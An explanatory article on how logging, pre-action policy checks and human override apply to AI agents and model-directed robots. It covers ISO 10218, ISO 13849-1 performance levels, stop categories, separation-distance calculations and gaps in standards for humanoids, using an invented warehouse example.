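# Logging, policy checks and override: standards for AI agents and robots that act

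## How do AI systems act on the world, and how does a standard come to bind them?

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Agents edit files, query databases, spend money and direct robots. A company that lets an agent do these things without a person performing each step has given it execution authority. The company then needs to be able to find out afterwards what the agent did, check actions against the company's rules beforehand, and stop the agent if it goes wrong. Makers of industrial machinery have faced similar problems for decades and have written many of their solutions into technical standards. How well those solutions apply to agents depends first on how a model's output produces an effect.

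### From a model's output to an effect

A language model produces text, so it needs other software to carry out actions. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the usual arrangement. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its inputs. To use one, the model outputs a structured request, called a tool call, with the tool's name and its arguments, such as a supplier, part number and quantity for a purchasing tool. The application around the model reads the request, runs the operation and sends the result back to the model. The application repeats this cycle until the model stops making tool calls, so one instruction from a person can set off a long chain of actions.

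An agent's model never runs anything itself. It sends requests to ordinary software, which can record each call, check it against a rule or hold it until a person approves. For some tools, however, including web search and code execution, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers, and the developer's application usually receives the request and the result together, after the operation has finished. The developer can log these calls but can block them only by disabling the tool altogether.

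A robot adds steps between a request and the resulting action. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system with two models in a chain. The orchestrator reasons in words about what the cameras show and breaks a task into steps, and the action model turns each step into movement. If a user asks the system to pack a suitcase for London, the orchestrator looks up the itinerary and the weather and instructs the action model to pack the rain jacket. The action model splits that instruction into segments of a few seconds each, some as small as closing the gripper.

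The orchestrator reaches the action model through a tool call. Hansen and Xu tell developers to declare action models and navigation software as tools, much as they would declare a web search (*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026). So a checkpoint on tool calls covers robots too, but only coarsely, because an instruction to put a box on a belt doesn't specify the arm's speed, force or path.

A motion controller, which is conventional software, converts target positions or speeds into motor commands many times a second. Industrial robots commonly also have a separate safety controller. It takes signals from emergency-stop buttons and laser scanners, and it slows or halts the robot when a reading crosses a limit, whatever the other components are commanding. Stopping when a person comes too close is a safety function, meaning a function of a machine whose failure would raise the risk of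 injury.

One reason to keep the safety controller separate, even when the model can see people, is that the model may misjudge when to stop. Hansen and Xu report that their orchestrator halts a humanoid robot when someone is nearby and resumes once the area is clear. But when they tested how precisely the model could time events in a video, its average error was 0.96 seconds. The test covered events such as when to stop pouring coffee, so it does not measure reactions to people. Still, a robot moving at one metre per second travels almost a metre in that time. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a safety benchmark for language models that direct humanoids, argues that simple monitors with fixed rules can easily enforce a limit such as halting when a person is within half a metre, and that the task needs no language model.

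Some research systems already separate proposing a command from approving it. In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026), a gate calculates where a robot could end up and alone decides which speed commands reach the robot. The experimenters ran their trials under supervision in a laboratory and warn against treating the result as safety certification. Checks can also be placed at different levels of a system. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists Safety Chip, which tests proposed actions against rules and sends violations back to the model for another attempt, and CORE, which filters the motion controller's output.

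Robots of this kind have begun to reach factories. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest action model on 10 November 2026. According to a Chinese news report, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), a humanoid running the model sorted metal brackets on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany with a 96% success rate over an undisclosed number of trials. A plant can tolerate a 4% failure rate when a robot sorts brackets, but not when the robot has to stop before it reaches a person.

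### A warehouse agent

Suppose a warehouse runs an agent that reads incoming orders, buys stock through a purchasing tool and sends jobs to a mobile robot with an arm. A supervisor monitors both from a desk and sometimes walks the floor. The agent might misread a quantity and buy 4,000 cartons of tape instead of 400. The robot might drive into a worker who steps out from behind a rack. Or the agent might send the robot to fetch a batch of recalled children's medicine and put it on the outgoing belt. In that last case, the robot moves slowly, touches nobody and drops nothing, but the harm happens in a customer's home.

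The wrong purchase never involves the robot, so the check for it belongs between the tool call and the supplier. The safety controller should prevent the collision. Delivering the recalled medicine would pass every test of speed and distance, because a laser scanner cannot detect a recall. The Gemini Robotics Team similarly distinguishes low-level collision avoidance from what it calls semantic safety, the common-sense knowledge that a box may be too heavy to lift or that a spill is a slip hazard.

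Faults above the level of motion are also fairly common. When the team tested its 2025 system on long tasks, 22% of the sub-tasks failed. Wrong plans or instructions accounted for 9 percentage points, failed movements for another 9, and misjudging when a step was complete for the remaining 4. With a general-purpose model as orchestrator, the total rose to 44.5%, and planning alone accounted for 25.5 points. Most bad plans would not have triggered even a perfectly working safety controller.

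### What a standard is and who writes it

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), share drafting rules. These define a standard as a document that experts agree by consensus and a recognised body approves, and that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use (ISO/IEC, 2021). ISO has more than 250 active technical committees, and its members, which are national standards bodies, each decide which committees to join as voting participants. The IEEE, an engineers' professional association, publishes its own standards. CEN and CENELEC develop European standards. They use the same ISO/IEC drafting rules, according to Standard Norge's *Opplæringstrinn II* (2024), a Norwegian course for standards writers.

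The verbs in a standard have fixed meanings. "Shall" marks a requirement, a criterion that someone can verify objectively and that nobody may deviate from while claiming to conform. "Should" marks a recommendation and "may" a permission. Drafters reserve "must" for constraints from outside the standard, such as a national law or a law of nature. A maker can therefore ignore the sentence "the supervisor should be able to stop the agent" and still claim conformity. Changing "should" to "shall" makes this a requirement, but the drafters then need a test, for instance how quickly the agent has to stop and from where the supervisor can stop it. The drafting rules forbid phrases like "sufficiently strong" because nobody can verify them objectively.

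Drafters also have to specify performance rather than design wherever possible. In the ISO/IEC example, a standard for a table should set the loads under which the table stays stable, not require four wooden legs. The equivalent for an agent's log would be to require that a reader can detect any later alteration, and to let the maker choose the database.

Performance rules matter even more because standards take years to develop. A text passes through a committee draft, a draft for public comment and a final draft. *International standardization*, a guide by the sensor maker Leuze, describes these drafts as useful signs of the state of the art even before adoption. ISO (2026) announced a single procedural rulebook with the IEC, in force since 5 October 2026. Under it, the vote on a new proposal takes eight weeks instead of twelve, and a project has to reach the approval stage within 36 months,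 as 濱岡 (2026) explains in *ISO/IEC Directives Part1 2026年版の改訂ポイント*. Google DeepMind went from Gemini Robotics 1.5 to 2.5 in little more than one year, so a standard that described a particular model design would probably be out of date by the time it was published.

### How a voluntary document comes to bind

ISO's *Consumers and Standards* calls standards voluntary agreements, and the drafting rules confirm that a standard by itself obliges nobody, so any obligation to follow one must come from outside the standard.

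A standard binds most directly when a law cites it and makes compliance compulsory. European product law usually takes a softer route, through harmonised standards. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), describes the process. A law states essential requirements in general terms. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to work out the detail, assesses the result and cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A maker who follows the standard then benefits from a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities assume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation both use this mechanism.

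A maker can ignore a harmonised standard, but then has to prove by other means that the product meets the law. This happens in the conformity assessment, where the maker or an outside body shows that a product meets its requirements. The presumption of conformity covers only what the standard covers, and an annex to each harmonised standard names the law concerned. The JRC adds that a document that only gives guidance and recommendations cannot create a presumption, which rules out much of the published advice on AI.

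Contracts work faster than legislation because no legislator has to act. The warehouse operator can write a named standard into its purchase terms, and a seller whose robot doesn't meet it is then in breach. The operator can also use a contract to require logs from a software supplier. But a contract generally binds only its parties, which do not include the worker behind the rack.

Insurers can also press firms to conform, by refusing cover or charging more for machines that don't. It is less clear how much they use this power. *The universe of European standards for machine safety*, from the Swiss accident insurer Suva, explains the standards to firms, which falls short of making them a condition of cover.

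When someone sues for negligence after a harm, the judge or jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care and can use a published standard to measure it. A company that departed from the standard will have to explain why. Following the standard helps a defendant but does not necessarily settle the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tug owners liable for losses in a storm because their boats lacked working radios, although most of the trade had not adopted them. By the same reasoning, a company might be at fault for running an agent without usable logs even if no standard yet requires them.

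### General, specific and organisational standards

Machinery safety standards form a hierarchy of three levels, and a robot maker has to work out which standards apply. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2024), which adopts an ISO report unchanged, explains the levels.

| Type | Covers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Principles for all machinery | ISO 12100, on risk assessment and risk reduction |
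| B | One safety aspect or one kind of safeguard | ISO 13849-1, on safety-related control systems; ISO 13850, on emergency stops |
| C | One kind of machine | ISO 10218-1, on industrial robots |

The examples come from ANSI, the American national body, whose B11 series of machine standards uses the same structure. Under ISO 12100, a designer defines the limits of the machine, including foreseeable misuse, then identifies the hazards, estimates and evaluates each risk, and reduces those that are too high. With a type C standard, a committee of manufacturers and safety bodies who know the machine and its accident history has in effect done this work in advance. If a type C standard differs from a type B standard, the type C standard prevails.

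The maker of the warehouse robot would therefore start with a type C standard and check that its scope covers the machine and that it deals with every significant hazard. Any hazard left over needs a full risk assessment under ISO 12100, and the maker must still assess risk even if the standard fits perfectly. According to ProductIP, a compliance vendor, a type B standard gives a presumption of conformity only where a type C standard or the maker's own risk assessment shows that the type B solution suits the machine.

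All of these are product standards, which concern what a machine has to do. Process standards concern how people do work such as developing or testing software. Management standards concern how an organisation runs itself through its policies, responsibilities and reviews. ISO's *Annex SL Harmonized approach for management system standards* (2021) gives every management standard the same clause numbers, titles and core text, so a firm that knows one can find what it needs in another.

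The JRC found that existing international work on AI tends to protect the objectives of the organisation using it, whereas the AI Act addresses risks to individuals and calls for standards centred on the product. The warehouse operator could therefore hold a valid management certificate, with an AI policy and an annual review, while its agent keeps records that are useless to an investigator.

### Log, policy check and override

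Logs are kept so that someone can later judge what happened, whether it complied with the rules and who was responsible. Auditability, the ability to make these judgments, depends on sufficient and trustworthy evidence. The JRC expects a logging standard to set minimum contents, such as times, software versions and users' actions and decisions. With these records, an investigator could work out whether the 4,000 cartons resulted from the agent misreading an order or the supervisor typing an extra zero.

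A policy check tests a proposed action against a written rule before the action runs. For example, it could hold any purchase above a set value or compare a batch number with the list of recalls. It works only if every action has to pass through it, and only for harms that somebody thought to write a rule about.

Override, which handles the remaining cases, is any means by which a person or an independent device pauses, stops, corrects or takes over an AI system's action. Examples include the supervisor's stop button and the scanner that halts the robot in front of a worker. Override has to work while events are still under way, and stopping is not always enough. A halted arm may still be holding a load overhead, and the supplier may have shipped the tape before the supervisor cancels the order.

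## What do the safety standards for industrial robots require?

The standards for industrial robots require a designer to find out how a machine could hurt someone, take steps in a fixed order to reduce that risk, and show that any electronics used in those steps are reliable enough. This method comes from ISO 12100 and ISO 13849-1, which cover all machinery. ISO 10218 applies it to robots and adds rules for stopping and for working near people.

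### Design out, guard, warn

Hazard identification under ISO 12100 usually takes place in a workshop where people with different knowledge of the machine go through a checklist of mechanical, electrical, thermal and other hazards, as Lundteigen explains in *Machine safety* (2026), a Norwegian university text. They consider transport, maintenance and fault-finding as well as normal operation. For each hazard, they estimate how severe an injury could be and how likely it is. The likelihood depends on how often people are exposed, how often the dangerous event happens and whether a person could get out of the way.

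If a risk is too high, the designer has to try remedies in order of effectiveness. The most effective is to design the hazard out, for instance by choosing a lighter arm for the warehouse robot or rounding the edges of its gripper. If that doesn't remove enough risk, the designer adds guards and protective devices, such as a fence or a laser scanner that stops the arm. Warnings, training and protective clothing deal only with the risk that remains, so a designer can't use a warning sign instead of a scanner just to save money. After each change the designer assesses the risk again, because a remedy can create a new hazard. For example, a fence can trap someone inside with the robot.

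A fence works without electricity, but a scanner can't protect anyone if a relay in its control circuit sticks. How well any safeguard that relies on a control system protects people therefore depends partly on how often that system fails.

### How reliable a safety function has to be

ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of safety functions by performance level, from a, the least reliable, to e, the most. A level applies to the whole safety function, from the sensor through the logic to the parts that cut power or apply the brakes. Lundteigen gives the range of failure rates for each level, and the last column of the table below shows them as years of non-stop running.

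| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a dangerous failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 1 in 100,000 up to 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 to 11 years |
| b | 1 in 333,000 up to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 in 1 million up to 1 in 333,000 | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 1 in 10 million up to 1 in 1 million | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 1 in 100 million up to 1 in 10 million | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

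A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to protect people, but someone is injured only if they need that protection before anyone notices the fault. The rates still matter for large fleets. A thousand robots running non-stop at the weak end of level d would together have about nine dangerous failures a year.

Where no robot standard fixes the level, the designer can derive it from how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid the harm. If the warehouse arm could cause a serious injury, and workers rarely come near it but couldn't dodge it, the risk graph in ISO 13849-1 gives level d. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes how the current edition tightened the judgement about avoidance. A designer has to assume that avoidance is scarcely possible if the danger arises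 too fast, leaves no room to escape or is hard to perceive. The designer may lower the required level by one step if the dangerous event is improbable, but has to justify and document that decision.

Designers reach the higher levels mainly through redundancy and diagnostics. Redundancy means adding a second, separate channel that can carry out the safety function if the first fails. Diagnostics are automatic tests that find faults before someone needs the function.

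A simplified example with invented numbers shows why a designer usually needs both a second channel and tests. Suppose one channel fails dangerously once in 500,000 hours on average, which is level c. If the designer adds an identical second channel but no tests, each channel has about a 30% chance of failing unnoticed over 20 years, so the chance that both fail is about 9%. That is roughly one loss of the function in 2 million hours, or level d. If the system instead tests both channels every day, and a technician repairs any fault at once, the function is lost only if both channels fail on the same day. By chance alone, this would happen about once in 10 billion hours.

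The real figure would be much worse, because one event, such as a voltage surge, can disable both channels at once. If 2% of failures disabled both channels, the function would fail about once in 25 million hours. That still meets level e, but adding a third identical channel would improve the figure very little. ISO 13849-1 therefore requires measures against such common causes, and DGUV notes that the designer has to document the assessment.

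The standard limits designers to five architectures, called categories B, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Categories B and 1 have a single channel without testing. Category 2 adds tests, which have to detect at least 60% of dangerous failures in each part of the channel. The tests have to run at least 100 times as often as the safety function is needed, or run when it is needed and prevent the hazard. In category 3, no single fault may disable the safety function. Category 4 also has to withstand a build-up of undetected faults, and its diagnostics have to detect 99% of dangerous failures.

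These calculations cover hardware that wears out or breaks at random. They don't cover a wrong specification or a programming error, which will be present in both channels from the start. ISO 13849-1 addresses such errors by setting rules for how people do the work. The 2023 edition requires a functional safety plan that covers activities and responsibilities from specification to later modification, and it requires reviews and tests at each stage of software development. Its software requirements contain nothing specific to AI.

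### What the 2025 edition changed

ISO revised both parts of ISO 10218 in February 2025, for the first time since 2011. Part 1 is for robot makers and treats the robot as a partly completed machine. Part 2 is for integrators, who add the gripper, the workpieces, the program and the safeguards. A robot's risk depends on its task, so it can't be judged safe in isolation. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), for example, contrasts handling a small hot metal bolt with handling a large box of paper tissues.

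A maker has to build in safety functions of the required reliability, measure the robot's stopping time and distance, and pass this information on. The integrator has to assess the risks of the finished application, lay out the space, choose and set the safeguards, and validate the result. Part 2's requirements apply to any company that does the integration, so if the warehouse operator bolts its own arm onto a mobile base, it is the integrator. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, warns that many firms buy equipment, put it together themselves and wrongly assume Part 2 doesn't concern them.

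Nelson Shea, who has chaired the ISO working group on industrial robot safety, calls the move from implied to explicit requirements the biggest conceptual change. Part 1 used to require only a few safety functions and now requires more than 20. The 2011 edition applied one rule to the reliability of safety functions, level d with a category 3 architecture. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, Part 2 now lists nearly every conceivable safety function and gives each a default level. An integrator can adopt the default or justify a different level with a more thorough risk assessment. IBF Solutions describes the annex with these levels as informative (guidance only), but ISO's table of contents marks it as normative (part of the requirements).

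#### Two classes of robot

Part 1 now separates very weak robots from the rest. A Class I robot has to meet three limits:

- its moving parts weigh no more than 10 kg;
- it can't move faster than 250 mm per second;
- it can't press with more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag.

These limits apply to the hardware's maximum capability, so a robot that can exceed them doesn't qualify for Class I even if its software keeps it within them. Every industrial robot outside Class I is in Class II.

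*New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) examines the classes for Inail, Italy's workplace accident insurer, using the final drafts. Class I safety functions need only level b, which a single channel without monitoring can reach. Class II functions generally need level d. The new edition also accepts level d with a tested single channel, provided the function has a dangerous failure less than about once in 2.3 million hours. If a robot's base moves, its weight includes the base, so the warehouse robot would almost certainly be in Class II.

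The 50-newton limit draws on research at the University of Mainz into when pressure starts to hurt. Ferraro and colleagues found the limit conservative but noticed unresolved problems in the test method. The drafts did not clearly define clamping force, and they gave a minimum contact area of 0.5 square centimetres in one place and 1 in another. A maker could get different pressures for the same robot depending on which area it used.

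Class I also moves some of the work to integrators. If a protective stop depends on a level b robot and a level c gripper in series, and their exact failure rates are unknown, the combined function can reach only level b, however good the gripper is. For a riskier job, the integrator has to add an independent safety function or find a robot with better architecture. Ferraro and colleagues wish the standard had identified which low-risk applications are safe by design, and which Class I features make a robot suitable for riskier work.

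#### Operating modes and cybersecurity

Part 1 sets requirements for automatic operation and for manual operation at reduced and high speed, as ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* explains. A person selects the mode with a lockable switch or an equivalent, such as an access code. Reduced speed is at most 250 mm per second. When someone programs a Class II robot from close by, they hold a three-position switch in its middle position. The robot stops if they let go or, in a panic, squeeze harder.

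ISO 13849-1 treats mode selection as a safety function if changing the mode turns other safety functions on or off. So if the warehouse agent could change the robot's mode with a tool call, the path from that call to the controller would need a performance level too. Preventing the agent from changing the mode would be simpler.

Both parts of ISO 10218 now contain cybersecurity requirements, but only for attacks that could affect safety. They cover an intruder who raises a robot arm's speed limit, for example, but not one who copies a warehouse's order history. ISO 13849-1 leaves IT security to other documents, but its 2023 edition requires designers to restrict remote access so that nobody can endanger a person standing unnoticed beside the machine.

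#### Adoption in the United States and Europe

The American version is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. A3 (2025), the automation trade association that publishes it, announced Parts 1 and 2 in September 2025 as the national adoption of ISO 10218, replacing an edition from 2012. Part 3, which covers companies that use robot cells, followed in January 2026, as the workplace-safety magazine ISHN (2026) reported. ISO has no counterpart to Part 3 because its standards don't address users, according to Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard*, so American experts wrote the text with Canadian colleagues. Under the American edition, the warehouse operator has its own requirements to meet, even if another firm integrated the robots.

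The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) made both parts of ISO 10218:2025 harmonised standards in Europe on 7 September 2026. They are listed under the Machinery Directive, and the same decision repeals the list from 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces the directive. The current edition of ISO 13849-1 joined the list in 2024, according to the *TC 128 Annual Report 2025* (2025) from NSAI, the Irish standards body.

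### Stopping a robot

Robot designers have to decide what happens to the power when a machine stops. ISO 10218-2 incorporates by reference IEC 60204-1, the standard for machines' electrical equipment, which distinguishes three stop categories. These stop categories are unrelated to the architecture categories in ISO 13849-1, despite the similar numbering.

A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately, and brakes or friction bring the machine to rest. It doesn't depend on the motion controller working correctly, but the arm may leave its planned path and the stop can strain the gears. In a category 1 stop, the controller uses the motors to slow the arm and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop slows the arm the same way but leaves the power on, so the arm can hold its position and restart quickly. Because a powered arm could still move, a safety function has to monitor it while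 it is stopped and cut the power if it moves.

The best category depends on what the robot is doing. Cutting power at once may be right for an empty arm, but an arm whose gripper needs power to hold a carton overhead could drop it, and a walking robot could fall over.

An emergency stop lets a person halt a machine when they see a danger, usually one that other safeguards have missed. Under ISO 13850, a single human action must trigger the stop, and the command takes priority over all other functions. The stop must be category 0 or category 1. The command stays in force until someone resets the device by hand, and the reset alone must not restart the machine.

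A scanner, light curtain or door switch triggers a protective stop automatically when a person gets too close. The stop may use any of the three categories, but category 2 requires the standstill to be monitored. In the warehouse, the scanner might stop the arm dozens of times a day as people walk past, and the arm could restart automatically once the space was clear if the risk assessment allowed it. Nobody should use the emergency stop for routine stops like these.

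This difference helps explain why the protective stop has a higher default performance level than the emergency stop. IBF Solutions reports level d for the protective stop and level c for the emergency stop. The protective stop is the main safeguard, so people depend on it far more often. The emergency stop is a backup that works only if someone notices the danger and reaches the button in time. Under ISO 12100, a designer can't count it as a substitute for proper guards.

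ISO 10218:2025 also requires a normal stop, such as for the end of a shift, that brings the machine to rest safely without the robot dropping what it is holding. IBF Solutions expects this to reduce the habit of using the emergency button as an off switch. None of these stops would cancel a purchase the agent had already sent to a supplier, because cancelling it requires an override in software.

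### Sharing space with people

Until 2025, the detailed rules for people and robots working together were in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016. ISO has moved most of them into Part 2 and some into Part 1. The new edition avoids the phrase "collaborative robot". ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) explains that only an application can be collaborative. For example, an arm that is harmless with a soft gripper becomes dangerous when fitted with a knife.

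Apart from letting a person guide the robot by hand, the standard offers two main ways for people and robots to share a space. One allows contact that is too gentle to injure the person. The other keeps the robot and the person apart while the robot is moving.

#### Power and force limiting

With power and force limiting, the integrator works out which parts of the body the robot could touch and how, then sets the robot's speed and force to keep contact within limits. The limits for clamping differ from those for a brief bump that pushes an arm aside, because a clamped hand can't move away. Force and pressure also have separate limits. A force of 50 newtons produces a pressure of 5 newtons per square centimetre when spread over 10 square centimetres of padding, but 100 newtons per square centimetre on a corner of half a square centimetre. The integrator therefore has to consider the carton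 and the gripper as well as the arm.

For a Class I robot, Ferraro and colleagues suggest that the limits on mass, speed and force may be enough to keep contact below the thresholds. The integrator still has to check this for each application. IBF Solutions says that power and force limiting has become much more important in practice, partly because robots that use it usually work without fences.

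A robot that might touch someone at any moment always has to move slowly enough for the contact to be harmless, even when no one is nearby. The warehouse arm handles hard-edged cartons at one metre per second, so keeping people at a distance suits it better.

#### Speed and separation monitoring

Speed and separation monitoring lets a robot move quickly while nobody is near. Sensors track the gap between robot and person, and the control system slows or stops the robot before the gap becomes too small. The minimum gap must allow for everything that can happen from when a person comes too close until the robot has stopped.

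ISO/TS 15066 gives a formula for this distance. With constant speeds for the person and for the robot before it brakes, it becomes:

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, T_r is the system's reaction time, T_s is the robot's stopping time and B is the distance it covers while braking. C allows for a hand or arm reaching past the point of detection before the sensor registers it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

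The figures below for the warehouse arm are invented. The mobile base is parked, and the arm and a worker on foot are moving straight towards each other.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person's approach while the system reacts and the arm stops | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.3 s) | 0.64 |
| Arm's travel before braking begins | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 |
| Arm's travel while braking | Invented measurement | 0.15 |
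| Intrusion allowance | Invented value | 0.10 |
| Uncertainty about the person's position | Invented value | 0.05 |
| Uncertainty about the arm's position | Invented value | 0.02 |
| Total | | 1.06 |

The scanner therefore has to trigger the stop while the worker is still at least 1.06 metres away. Under ISO/TS 15066, designers assume the walking speed used here, 1.6 metres per second, when the system doesn't measure people's speed.

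More than half of the distance comes from the person's own movement. Slowing the arm helps mainly because a slower arm stops sooner, which gives the person less time to approach. Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 metres, because both the person and the arm keep moving. If the system took one second longer to recognise the worker, the distance would grow by 2.6 metres, and a robot in a busy aisle would spend much of the day stopped.

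The stopping figures must be realistic for the job. An arm at full stretch with a heavy carton takes longer to stop than an empty one, so an integrator who used the empty arm's figures would set the scanner too close. Part 1 has a normative annex on measuring stopping time and distance, and includes safety functions that keep either below a set limit.

Part 2 of the 2025 edition has a normative annex on calculating separation distance, and an integrator who claims conformity must use that annex rather than the 2016 formula. The intrusion allowance involves ISO 13855, a separate standard on where to place safeguards. Part 2 cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 by date, so only that edition counts for conformity with Part 2, although the European Commission listed the 2024 edition as harmonised in September 2026.

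Part 2 counts warehouses as industrial workplaces and includes arms fixed to mobile platforms, but it excludes hazards that come from the platform's mobility. The calculation therefore applies only while the base is parked, and doesn't cover a worker stepping out from behind a rack while the whole robot is driving. The designer has to use other standards for that hazard, such as ISO 3691-4 on driverless industrial trucks.

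### What records the standards require

Most of the records these standards require are written before the robot starts work. The designer has to write a testable specification for each safety function. According to DGUV, a specification under ISO 13849-1 should include the triggering event, the required reaction, the performance level, the permitted response time, the modes in which the function is active and the conditions for restarting. For the warehouse scanner, the specification might require a protective stop at performance level d whenever a person comes within 1.06 metres in automatic mode, with the arm at rest within 0.4 seconds.

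A reviewer checks the specification before detailed design begins. Validators later compare the finished system with the specification, following a written plan and keeping a written record. Every safety function, whatever its architecture, needs at least one functional test in addition to any analysis. For the scanner, a tester might move a target towards the arm at several points and measure where the arm stops.

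Settings need their own records because a wrong setting can make a well-designed safety function useless. If someone typed 0.16 metres into the scanner's software instead of 1.06, the scanner, logic and brakes would work correctly, but the arm would still hit the worker. ISO 13849-1 allows only authorised people to change safety parameters by hand, and its 2023 edition has more detailed requirements for documenting how they do so. Part 2 of ISO 10218 has a clause on verifying the settings of safety functions. Makers must also tell integrators which tests to repeat after someone changes a component or adds hardware or software that could affect safety.

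At handover, the user should receive an instruction handbook for the whole cell. Nelson Shea says it covers the intended use, the limits of the robot's range of motion, installation, first set-up and recommended training. Part 2 also has headings for the handbook's required content on safety functions, cybersecurity and remote interventions.

None of these documents is a running log of decisions. Neither part of ISO 10218 lists logging or event records in its table of contents, and the records that ISO 13849-1 requires cover the design, testing and settings of the safety system. After a collision in the warehouse, an investigator could use the documents to find out the distance the integrator had set and whether anyone had tested it. To learn which job the agent had sent to the robot, and why, the investigator would need logs that the operator had kept for some other reason.

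## What do those standards leave out when a learned model directs the robot?

ISO 10218 and ISO 13849-1 suit an arm that does a known job in a fixed place and has safety functions specified in advance. A robot directed by a learned model may drive or walk, which can put it outside ISO 10218. Nobody can write a full specification for the model, so ISO 13849-1 offers no good way to grade it. The robot can also hand someone the wrong object while staying within every speed and force limit.

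### Which standard covers which robot

| Robot | Standard | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial arm | ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | Leaves out hazards from a moving base |
| Driverless industrial truck | ISO 3691-4 | Excludes balancing robots |
| Industrial mobile robot | ANSI/A3 R15.08 in the United States; ISO 26058-1 in draft | The ISO draft leaves applications to a later part |
| Personal care robot | ISO 13482 | Leaves out industrial workplaces |
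| Balancing or walking robot | ISO 25785-1, in draft | Covers industrial workplaces only |

The warehouse robot is a wheeled base with an arm, so it needs both ISO 10218 for the arm and ISO 3691-4 for the driving. Both standards can miss hazards that arise from combining the arm and the base. For example, if the arm sticks out into an aisle while the base turns, the designer may have to assess that hazard separately under ISO 12100.

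The American standard R15.08 deals with the combination directly and sorts industrial mobile robots by whether the base carries nothing, equipment such as a conveyor, or an arm. ISO is working on a counterpart, ISO 26058-1. According to ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots*, the committee has collected comments on a working draft, which is an early stage. The draft excludes trucks that ISO 3691-4 covers, so a maker would first have to decide whether its robot counts as a truck.

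ISO 13482 (2014) covers personal care robots, such as those that fetch things at home or help someone walk. Its revision extends the scope to service robots.

None of the published ISO standards fits a humanoid in a factory. According to *ISO/NP 25785-1*, a notice of a proposed new standard from the British standards body BSI, ISO 3691-4 excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 doesn't address industrial settings. Yet companies were already using such robots.

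ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It covers robots with legs, wheels or other means of travel that need active control to stay upright, and so may fall if someone cuts the power. ISO limits the scope to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so the standard would not cover a humanoid in a shop. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control. A humanoid could therefore come under the standard only when a model takes over from the person steering it.

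By June 2026 ISO had begun consulting on a committee draft. According to Novanta, a components maker with a seat in the working group, the work began in July 2025 and should take three years, which points to publication in mid-2028 (*How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, 2026). One of the group's main difficulties is writing requirements clear enough to ensure safety without fixing the design of fast-changing control systems. Europe plans to adopt the text. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* gives 9 January 2026 as the start of the European project, and *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1:2026* (2026), from the Serbian standards body ISS, links the project to the Machinery Regulation. The text could later become a harmonised standard.

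An IEEE study group of more than 60 people spent over a year looking for gaps in the standards for humanoids. Oitzman (2025), in *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*, describes three areas where the group wants new work:

- Classification: standards bodies need an agreed way to describe a humanoid's abilities and uses before they can tell which standards apply to it.
- Stability: they need measures and tests of how well a robot keeps its balance and how it behaves when it falls.
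- Interaction with people: they need guidance on working together safely, on making the robot's behaviour understandable and on training users.

Aaron Prather, who led the group, also lists emotional influence among the risks that existing standards overlook (Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*). He expected the new standards to take 18 to 36 months from September 2025, which would put them between March 2027 and September 2028. Oitzman concluded that makers could not safely deploy humanoids in close collaboration with people until the standards were ready. Humanoids were nevertheless sorting brackets on Mercedes-Benz production lines by November 2026, and China was writing its own humanoid standards.

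### Why a performance level doesn't fit a learned model

Finishing ISO 25785-1 would settle which rules apply to a humanoid's body, but the model that directs the robot would be no easier to certify.

Suppose an integrator wanted to replace a laser scanner with a camera and a neural network that recognises people. Under the scanner's specification, the arm must stop if anything comes within 1.06 metres. The network's specification would need to define a person, including one who is crouching, carrying a mattress or wearing white in front of a white wall. Developers train networks on examples because they can't write such a definition. A reviewer can therefore test the network on a sample of cases but has no complete rule to check it against.

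Networks also fail differently from relays. A relay wears out at a rate that barely depends on who is standing in front of the robot, whereas a network may work for months, then miss a person in unusual clothing, and it will probably miss that person again the next day. A second copy of the network doesn't help, because it would make the same mistake, and a different network helps only where its mistakes differ. Diagnostics won't find the fault either, because no part has broken.

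A small error rate can still mean frequent failures. If the warehouse needs a protective stop 30 times a day and the network misses one person in 1,000, the network will fail about once a month. Performance level d allows, on average, no more than one dangerous failure in 114 years of operation.

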